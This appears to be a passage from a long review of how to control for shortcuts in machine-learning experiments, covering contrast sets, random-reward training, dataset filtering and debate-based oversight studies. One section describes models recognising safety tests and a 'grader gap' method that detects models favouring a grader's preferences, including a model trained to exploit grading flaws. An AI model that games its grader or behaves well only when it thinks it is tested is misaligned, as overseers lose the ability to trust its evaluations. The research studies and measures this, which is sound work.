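The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a mouse learned to run to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The small amount of variation that solved the problem in CoinRun would not have been enough here.

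### Matched pairs

HANS and CoinRun each test for a particular shortcut. Matched pairs can detect shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because researchers only need to know which fact should change the answer.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to ten datasets. Experts made small edits to items from each test set, usually changing the correct answer. In one item, the model must judge whether a caption about two similarly coloured chow dogs fits a pair of photos. The caption is true, but changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats makes it false. Producing about 1,000 such items took roughly a week of one person's work. Models' accuracy was up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

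The scores that a shortcut can earn on matched pairs follow from a short argument. Suppose the two items *x* and *x*′ in each pair differ only in one fact, and the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A fixed rule *f* that ignores this fact can't tell the items apart, so

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

A rule that uses only the shortcut gives both items in a pair the same answer, which is right for exactly one of them. Over the whole test, it scores 50% on items and 0% on pairs, if a pair counts only when both answers are right. With three possible answers, as in sentence-pair inference, the rule may get both items wrong, so it scores at most 50% on items.

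A rule that guesses can do slightly better on pairs. If it answers "yes" with probability *p* regardless of the item, it gets both answers right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 25%, when *p* is one half. A pair score should therefore be clearly above 25% to count as evidence that a model uses the fact.

The pair score is also more informative than the item score. A model that uses the fact correctly in 60% of pairs and ignores it in the rest gets 60% of pairs right but 80% of items, because it still gets one item right in each of the other pairs. If a model's item accuracy *a* is at least one half, its pair score can range from 2*a* − 1, when every mistake falls in a different pair, to *a*, when the mistakes come two to a pair. An item score of 80% could therefore mean a pair score anywhere from 60% to 80%.

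These guarantees cover only rules that ignore everything the edit changed. In one example from Gardner and colleagues, rewriting several phrases turns a negative film review into a positive one, so that the gags become "hilarious" and the premise "perfect". A rule that counts positive words would get both versions right without understanding either review. Edits can also create new shortcuts. If editors always turn true statements into false ones by adding "not", a model can pass by looking for that word. Editing in both directions, so that the same words appear equally often with each answer, would remove this clue.

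Gardner and colleagues accept that their test can show a model has not learned the intended rule but cannot confirm that it has. They recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits and publish them with the dataset, which makes the creators decide in advance what a model must get right. They also advise against choosing edits by checking which ones fool a current model, because the test would then reflect that model's mistakes.

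### Training with random rewards

Another kind of control changes the training signal instead of the test. If researchers believe that a reward taught a model something, they can train a second copy of the model with rewards unrelated to the right answers. If that copy improves about as much, they can't credit the improvement to the information in the original reward.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In the usual form of this training, the model earns a reward of 1 for each practice problem it answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared this reward with four others.

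| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But in other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, random and wrong rewards usually improved scores little or lowered them. The gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training cutoff. On those problems, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

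Part of the explanation seems to be that the model already had a useful habit of reasoning by writing code, although it couldn't run any. It did this in 65% of its answers, which were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even with the random and wrong rewards. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a limit on how much one training step can change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random.

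The habit of writing code can't account for the whole gain. If answers with and without code had stayed as accurate as before, writing code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. That is about half the gain from the coin toss.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes two other explanations. One is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. The other is that the gains depend on the model's strength, since some studies have also found them outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts and settings, and the review leaves the question open. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the starting scores in such papers and argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the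 prompt.

### Why the model's starting ability matters

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these results depend on how good the model already is at the task. They measured that ability by the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is right, so a model can count as strong even if its first answer is often wrong. The table shows percentage accuracy for two general-purpose models on mathematics, on logic puzzles, and on "Operation" tasks from a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

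| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Rewards for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

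Wu and colleagues classed Qwen as strong at mathematics and both models as strong at Operation. In these three cases, random rewards produced about half the gain that correct rewards did. Memorisation can't easily explain the Operation results, because neither model could complete any of those problems exactly when given its opening. On tasks where the models were weak, random rewards mostly had no effect or reduced performance.

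The pattern has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the logic puzzles by 8.7 points, although Qwen was weak at them. Rewards for wrong answers lowered its score by 4.4 points on another set of tasks, where Wu and colleagues classed it as strong. They found the same general pattern for other surprising results, such as successful training on a single example.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem, and rewarded its answers by coin toss. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The gain depended on keeping the instruction. The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens or coin-toss rewards, so it must already have had most of the ability, and training made it more likely to use it.

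Suppose researchers try a new way to supervise a model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its MATH-500 score rises by 20 points. Random rewards would have done as well, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned from their supervision. Training Llama on logic puzzles is a much better test. Correct rewards raised its score from 0.8% to 21.0%, while random ones left it at zero, so nearly all the improvement depended on the information in the rewards.

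Even if a random-reward control produces the same gains as correct rewards, the correct rewards may have taught the model something that it could also have learned another way. Rewards for wrong answers are harder to interpret than random ones because they carry some information. Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that the model gave most often, so the reward still favoured plausible, properly finished attempts.

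### Recognising the test and guessing what the grader wants

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Adding more scenarios that the model also thinks are tests can't reveal this. This is a practical problem because, by late 2026, leading models often considered the possibility that they were being tested during safety tests.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model that nobody is checking, but a capable model may not believe it. This is why Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents instead. Besides the honesty test, they used simple choices of coding style, where neither option is better. Python programmers, for instance, can write a repeated operation as a "for-loop" or as a more compact "list comprehension". One copy of a model read documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops,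 and another copy read the reverse. The researchers then calculated

grader gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

where *r*₁ is how often the first copy wrote comprehensions rather than loops, and *r*₂ is how often the second copy did. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the developer has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. The two copies work like a matched pair, except that the difference is in what the model believes and not in the test item.

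Including the developer's opposite preference rules out some innocent explanations. If the documents had said only that graders like comprehensions, the model might have written more of them because it assumed users liked them too, or simply because the documents mentioned them. Here, both copies read about both styles, and each had to choose between the graders' preference and the developer's.

The gap grew during o3's training, while similar gaps between users, developers and an invented law stayed near zero. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the ordinary version. The researchers also trained three models to please a particular authority, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right authority each time.

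A drawback of training on invented documents is that the new model may differ from the original in other ways. A large gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader, which could be to gain approval for its own sake or to avoid being changed. Awareness of the grader is weaker evidence than a gap, since a model may think about the grader and still do the right thing. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

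### Avoiding shortcuts or keeping one on purpose

Researchers who want to claim that a method teaches a model the intended objective should look for a task without a shortcut, because a shortcut that earns the same score undermines the claim. But if they want to know which rule a model will learn when its training data allow several, the task needs a shortcut as one of those rules.

For this reason, researchers have kept a shortcut in many useful experiments. They always put the coin at the end of the level, for example. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier study that trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using wolf pictures deliberately chosen to have snow in them. The classifier learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. Because the researchers knew about the snow, they could test for it directly, whereas a shortcut they had overlooked could have passed for success.

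An experiment of this kind needs many training runs. In one maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a general preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) then trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game. The agents were detecting the object through one of the image's colour channels, and repeating the training with a different random seed could change their preference.

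The gem experiment also has no right answer unless the researchers choose one. Nothing in training indicated whether the goal was yellow things or lines, so an agent that picks the gem has not made a mistake. The result is evidence about what the agent tends to learn, and it is evidence of a failure only if the researchers said beforehand that they wanted lines.

Planted shortcuts also tend to be more reliable than natural ones. The coin was at the end of every ordinary training level, while an annotation artifact usually predicts the right label in most examples but not all. Another of the maze games is closer to the natural case. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Collecting keys was a good but imperfect guide to reward in those mazes. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent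 went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Researchers who keep a shortcut in a task can check its effect by repeating the training without it. In CoinRun, agents trained on enough levels with randomly placed coins went for the coin. The game was therefore not too hard for them, and the original agent ran past the coin because its position had been fixed in training.

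## Whether any dataset can be free of shortcuts

Placing coins at random removed one known shortcut from CoinRun. A more ambitious aim is a dataset with no shortcuts, where a model could only score high by doing the task as intended. To judge whether such a dataset is possible, researchers first needed a testable definition of a shortcut.

### Tasks in which no single word gives the answer

The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature predicts the label. With *K* possible labels, every feature *x*ᵢ must satisfy

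*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 1/*K*

In language tasks the features are usually words. A film review that contains "amazing" is probably positive, but the word also occurs in sarcasm and after "not", so a competent reader works out the opinion from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues argue that a model relying on "amazing" has learned how often reviewers use the word, which is a fact about reviewers rather than language. Under their definition, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even if it seems sensible.

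Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write them. The paper models a writer's bias as a habit of rejecting ideas. The writer thinks of an unbiased example, and if it pairs the word with a label that doesn't seem to suit it, discards the idea with probability *r* and thinks of another. With two labels, the share of the word's examples that carry the favoured label becomes

1 / (2 − *r*)

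If a writer discards half the negative reviews containing "amazing", two thirds of the remaining reviews with that word are positive. If the writer discards all of them, the share is 100%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look similar to what people produce, not that people think this way. Collecting more examples from the same writers doesn't help, because the positive share settles at 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of negative reviews discarded, rather than at one half. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all picked up the same habit from the instructions.

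To detect such biases, the researchers use a standard test for proportions:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times a word appears, *p̂* is the share of those appearances that carry a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and a word appears 100 times, half of them in examples labeled "contradiction". Then *p*₀ is one third and *z* is about 3.5. If the share were 36%, *z* would be only about 0.6, which chance easily explains. Over 10,000 appearances, the same 36% gives a *z* of about 5.7, so small biases become detectable in large datasets.

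A *z* of 3.5 is strong evidence that a word is correlated with a label if somebody suspected the word in advance, but weak evidence if the word turned up in a search. SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset built from photo captions, contains 28,000 distinct words, and about six of them would reach 3.5 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5, and a very large number of words still exceeded it. The words "for" and "to" had the highest values for the neutral label, and a person reading examples would be unlikely to pick them out.

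A high *z* means that a bias almost certainly exists, but not that it would improve a model's accuracy much. Guessing "contradiction" whenever the 36% word appears would beat chance by less than three percentage points. To test whether models learn such biases anyway, the researchers gave trained models inputs that were blank except for a single word. For a model trained on SNLI, the probability of the matching label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* than for the 50 with the lowest. For a model trained on RTE, a far smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. A one-word input is unnatural, as the paper acknowledges, so the same words may matter less in full sentences.

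*ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark on inferring characters' mental states, applies this test to the answer options of four benchmarks and reports the fewest biased words in its own. It counts a word as biased if its *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, but about one unbiased word in 20 would pass that threshold by chance. The count also tends to grow with the size of a dataset, so the comparison is fair only if the four benchmarks are similar in size.

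Rewriting examples can remove word biases if the edits change the label about half the time, because each label is then about equally likely whatever words remain. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the median word came with a changed label 43% of the time, and almost all the biases disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label and the biases stayed, presumably because the editors swapped positive words for negative ones, which leaves each word with its usual label. The mathematical result assumes that edits to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues consider unrealistic for human editors.

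### How much the rest of the input adds

Testing one word at a time misses clues spread over several words. A measure called usable information can cover any part of the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced it to fix an awkward feature of classical information theory, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, an encrypted message is as informative as the original. Xu and colleagues measure only what a given family of models, *V*, can extract:

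*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the average surprisal, in bits, of the correct label *Y* under the family's best model given the input *X*. The surprisal is one bit if the model gives the correct label a probability of one half, and two bits if it gives it a quarter. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same average for the best model that receives no input. With three equally common labels, *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is 1.58 bits, which is the most information about the label that any input could provide.

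*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates this by training one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on blank ones. The table shows the results for BERT on SNLI, averaged over the three labels.

| What BERT sees | Usable information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 |
| Both sentences, with the words shuffled | 1.11 |
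| The hypothesis only | 0.57 |
| Only the words that the sentences share | 0.30 |
| The premise only | 0.00 |

Shuffling removes only 6% of the usable information, so BERT gets little from word order on this dataset.

The useful question for choosing a task is how much the full input adds to the part that a heuristic sees. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define this by comparing a model that sees only the heuristic's part, *B*, with one that sees *B* and the rest of the input, *X*:

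*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *X*)

If *B* is the hypothesis and *X* the premise, the SNLI figures give 1.19 − 0.57 = 0.62 bits, so slightly more than half of the information BERT can use depends on the premise. Subtracting the hypothesis's separate score from the premise's would give 0.00 − 0.57 = −0.57 bits. That would be badly misleading, because the premise provides nothing alone but is informative in combination with the hypothesis.

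The same calculation works for hand-written heuristics. In a dataset of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the full posts contained 0.72 bits of information that BERT could use. When they deleted everything except 50 offensive words, 0.49 bits remained, so a word list accounts for about two thirds of the usable information.

These figures change as models get stronger. Adding models to a family can only reduce the surprise of its best member or leave it the same, so the usable information in the hypothesis, and in the full input, can rise but not fall. The premise adds the difference between the two, which can move either way. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a label encoded in a highly nonlinear form, which linear models may be almost unable to use even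 though the information is all there. A more flexible model might read it easily. This happened with the Ukrainian judges' exam, where GPT-5.6 found answers in options that had been almost no use to Claude Haiku 4.5.

The estimates also depend on training. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that, with large language models, nothing guarantees that training has found the best model in the family. Poor training makes an input look less informative than it is, so a reassuringly low estimate for the hypothesis could mean that the model learned badly. Too much training also lowers the estimates. Ethayarajh and colleagues' estimates were lowest after ten passes through the data, although accuracy had barely dropped, because the models became less sure of the right labels before they started getting them wrong.

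### Filtering out predictable examples

Once researchers can measure how predictable each example is, they can delete the most predictable ones. The best-known method is AFLite, which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of pronoun puzzles.

1. Researchers train a language model on a small sample of the dataset and then discard the sample. For WinoGrande this was 6,000 of 53,000 puzzles.
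2. The model converts each remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. The program splits the examples at random many times. Each time, a simple linear classifier learns to predict labels from the numbers in one part and is scored on the other.
4. Each example gets a predictability score, the share of classifiers that labelled it correctly when they had not trained on it.
5. The program deletes the highest-scoring examples, up to a fixed number and only above a set threshold, and returns to step 3. It stops when too few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

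The method does not require anyone to guess what the shortcut is. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied it to SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, using three different models for the conversion in step 2. The table gives percentage accuracy on each version of the dataset.

| Model used for filtering | Training examples left | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
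|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550,000 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| ESIM, an older network | 138,000 | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost, since it scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. The gap between the hypothesis-only score and human accuracy grew from 16 points to 29. But the hypothesis-only score of 48.5% is still well above the one third expected from guessing if the labels stayed balanced, so even the strictest filter left many clues in the hypotheses. Human accuracy also fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may have removed some examples that were easy for legitimate reasons.

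RoBERTa's own drop is partly due to the filter, which deleted the examples that a classifier based on RoBERTa could predict, so tests on other datasets are more informative. The researchers trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered SNLI and tested it on HANS, using only the cases where word-sharing heuristics give the wrong answer. Its accuracy on the three types of example rose from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%, although it had trained on a third of the data. However, the correct answer in all these cases is "no entailment", so a model that had only become less likely to answer "entailment" would also have improved.

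Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to selecting examples by whether a model fails on them. This can remove all the examples that test a skill the task requires, because the filtering model already has that skill. It also favors new models that make different errors, even if they don't make fewer. Suppose the filtering model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and those 100 become the benchmark. A new model that gets 100 entirely different items wrong would score 100% on it.

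Later work partly supports this. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) describes an earlier study in which Phang and colleagues filtered several datasets against one model at a time. The ranking of other models depended on which model was used for filtering, and a model ranked lower on data filtered against its own pretrained base.

Recent benchmarks often use a panel of models instead, and Li proves that a panel member's vote can't raise its own score. For example, a benchmark might keep a question if fewer than two of four models answer it correctly. One member's vote then matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the benchmark drops the question if the member answers correctly and keeps it otherwise, so the member's vote only keeps questions it got wrong.

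The practical effect seems limited. Li examined the MMLU questions kept after filtering and review for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that college-subject test. Model rankings changed more on these questions than on comparison sets of similar difficulty, but mainly among models scoring near chance and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family had supplied half the votes used for filtering. Li did not establish any reversal in rank among the filtering models and systems unrelated to them.

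### Too little balancing and too much

Filtering and rewriting are both ways of balancing a dataset, so that each clue appears equally often with every label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing can't fully succeed. It describes an arms race in which researchers filter a dataset, larger models solve it within a year or two, and researchers filter the next one more strictly. On HellaSwag, for example, the best score rose from 47% to 93%.

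One of their toy examples shows why balancing single words isn't enough. The training set for a sentiment task has four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still label every phrase correctly by memorising pairs of words. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and would have no basis for labelling "good" alone.

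If researchers also balanced pairs of words, "very good" would have to be negative as often as positive, and a model would learn nothing from the training set. The same argument applies to longer texts. If the longest text has *n* words and researchers balance every combination of up to *n* words, every complete text must appear equally often with each label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful middle ground exists. Some artificial tasks have one. If the label is whether three tossed coins show an odd number of heads, any one or two of the coins are useless for predicting it, but all three together determine it (though a model could still memorise the eight combinations). Nothing guarantees that a natural language task has such a middle ground, or that filtering would stop there.

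They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Much of what people understand depends on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is pleased. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader who made none would understand very little. A model trained on data balanced to remove them might lose knowledge it needs.

This disagreement with Gardner and colleagues is partly about purpose. Both groups accept that "amazing" helps to classify ordinary reviews. Gardner and colleagues want to control for it when testing whether a model understands how language expresses sentiment, while Schwartz and Stanovsky would train models on more negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change a word's meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky also want models to be able to decline to answer. They gave RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I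 thought", which could be praise or criticism. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise". This is only one example, but a test without a "can't tell" option rewards such guesses.

### When a word should predict the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, asks which correlations are worth removing. Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review, so the *z*-test would flag both. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" exists only because these reviewers like pizza, so it could vanish with other reviewers. The correlation with "amazing" would fail only if the word changed its meaning or writers began to negate it more often.

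Eisenstein builds a small grammar to show that a word's correlation with the label and its effect on the label are separate matters. Half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and a number *α* sets how strongly the topic goes with the opinion. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is

(1 + *α*) / 2

With *α* at 0.5, 75% of pizza reviews are positive, although changing a review's topic never changes its label. Setting *α* to zero removes the correlation between topic and label and has no drawbacks.

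Removing the correlation with "delicious" is much harder. Writers would have to express praise by negating a bad word ("wasn't disappointing") often enough to offset direct praise. To make both the adjective and the verb uninformative, half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones would need a negation. Real text is very unlikely to meet that condition, and a larger grammar would add more like it. Even in a dataset that met them all, a word could pass the *z*-test and still matter to the meaning, since changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still reverse the label.

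Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify a harmful correlation, and that somebody who knows the task has to say which changes to the input should not affect the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that some features mislead models even though the label depends on them, and argues that these are more common in language tasks than misleading features that are irrelevant to the label. Negation in Eisenstein's grammar is one such feature. A model that treats every negation as a sign of criticism has learned a shortcut, but a model trained to ignore negation would be worse.

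### Clearing a dataset of named heuristics

Another approach is to leave the shortcut in the data but vary it, and to train models to rely on whatever stays constant. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for data collected in several environments, using a number *γ* to measure how differently the environments shift the misleading features. If *γ* is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the intended feature, just as more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not have helped. In one setting, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/*γ*², so doubling *γ* cuts it to a quarter, provided that the environments vary every misleading feature. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

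They also construct cases in which the data are sufficient, but only an impractically long exhaustive search can find the intended feature, assuming that a related search problem is as hard as it appears. These are worst cases in a simplified model, so ordinary datasets may be easier. But the cases show that a training method can fail to remove a shortcut even when the data contain enough information to remove it.

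Researchers can vary a shortcut on purpose only if they know about it, and language models can help them list more suspected shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) shows a model batches of training examples without their labels and asks for patterns that recur but shouldn't logically matter. These can involve particular words, the structure of a text or the relation between its parts. The model must write each suggestion as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input, so researchers can check it on the whole dataset. The method still misses any shortcut that the model doesn't suggest.

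A dataset's creators can show that particular shortcuts don't work on it, but not that it has no shortcuts at all. For example, they can report that no single word predicts the label, or, in natural language inference, that a named model trained only on the hypotheses does no better than chance. Any task that a model can learn from examples must contain some pattern that predicts the answer, and nobody can tell from the labels alone whether that pattern is the one the creators intended.

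## Oversight experiments: what a judge or a shortcut scores without the method

Ruling out particular shortcuts matters a great deal in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A typical experiment gives a weak supervisor some kind of help and measures whether its judgments improve, or whether a stronger model learns more from them. The help can add little if the supervisor can already do the task alone, and a shortcut that works on the task can raise the score without improving the supervision.

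In an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions much better than both the assistant alone and people without it. Both comparisons were necessary because participants could have matched the assistant's score by copying its answers, or the unaided score by ignoring it.

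### Screening questions with hurried readers

Many oversight experiments use QuALITY, a reading test with four answer options per question. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write questions about texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. The researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming the text or searching it for a keyword.

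To check this, they had five people answer each question under a time limit. These readers saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds with the text and another 5 to choose. Three or five other people read the whole text without a time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong but the untimed ones got it right. Writers earned bonuses for hard questions, which make up about half of the 6,737 questions in the final dataset.

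Because people did the screening, the hard questions don't simply reflect one model's mistakes, which was Bowman and Dahl's worry about filtering with models. But people may miss clues that a model would use, so Pang and colleagues also tested some shortcuts. Choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the text was right 26.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A partial-input baseline given only the question and options scored 43.3% on all questions and 38.2% on the hard ones. The best model that was also given excerpts from the text scored 55.4% and 46.7%, while people scored 93.5% and 89.1%.

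The screening therefore left plenty of room for improvement, but it did not remove every clue from the questions and options. The models were from 2021, and newer ones may find more clues.

### Why debate studies hide the passage

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. The idea is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so the judge can reach answers it could not have found alone.

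In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) first tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten tasks, and on nine of them it did worse than it could without a debate. Claude 2, a weaker model, did not benefit from debates between GPT-4 models either. The researchers attribute this to such a judge being able to rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate.

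They therefore switched to QuALITY and hid the text from the judge. The debaters could read and quote it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to know. They kept questions that all of the unhurried readers but fewer than half of the hurried readers had answered correctly. The debaters argued over the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

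Debaters also conceded less often on QuALITY, because a long story usually contains quotations that seem to support either side. On tests such as MMLU, a model assigned the wrong answer would often admit that it was wrong. A judge could then score 100% by choosing whichever debater had not conceded, and that score would not measure how well debate works against a determined liar.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge reads the text |
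|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

The "adviser" is a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. A judge would score 50% by always believing it, so the language model judge, at 54%, gained very little from the adviser.

The unaided scores confirm that the judges could seldom answer without help. Nobody could judge the same question twice, so people's unaided score of 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which makes the 28-point gain approximate. However, people judging ordinary debates between GPT-4 models were 86% to 92% accurate across several sets of questions, so differences between sets probably explain little of the gain.

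### Arguments or quotations

Hiding the text from the judge makes room for debate to help, but any improvement could come simply from the debaters giving the judge the parts of the text it needs. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the quotations or the arguments. The language model judge did best with quotations alone, next best with both, and worst with arguments alone. In a survey of 16 human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

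The judges may therefore have needed only two selections of verified quotations. More rounds of debate didn't make the language model judges more accurate, which also suggests that the debaters' replies to each other mattered little. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and add that people supervising a far more capable system may have no reliable tool for checking its evidence. A study that claims debate helps a judge weigh arguments should at least compare debate with quotations alone.

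Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. On the three with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all of them did better when they could read the text themselves. On five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B do worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but the debaters were copies of the same model, so we can learn little about weak judges from that result.

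Hiding the text from the judge doesn't help if the judge already knows the answer. One task, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The researchers warn that models probably know many of the facts, so an unaided judge may not need the article.

When the single adviser argued for the answer it believed, it was right 88% of the time on the hidden-text tasks, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 88%. Judges scored higher with this adviser than with a comparable form of debate, but they were much worse at noticing when the adviser was wrong, which is the skill that matters most for oversight. Overall accuracy hid this weakness because the adviser was usually right.

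### Debate with nothing hidden

More recently, researchers have looked for tasks where the judge sees everything and still needs help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most had unreliable labels or had already been mastered by models. They chose programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, a second copy of it agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right.

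They avoided accuracy as the score because a judge can earn a high one by always giving the same verdict. Their alternative, macro-F1, scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions. For each group,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict, and recall is the share of the group that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 on the correct solutions and 0 on the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

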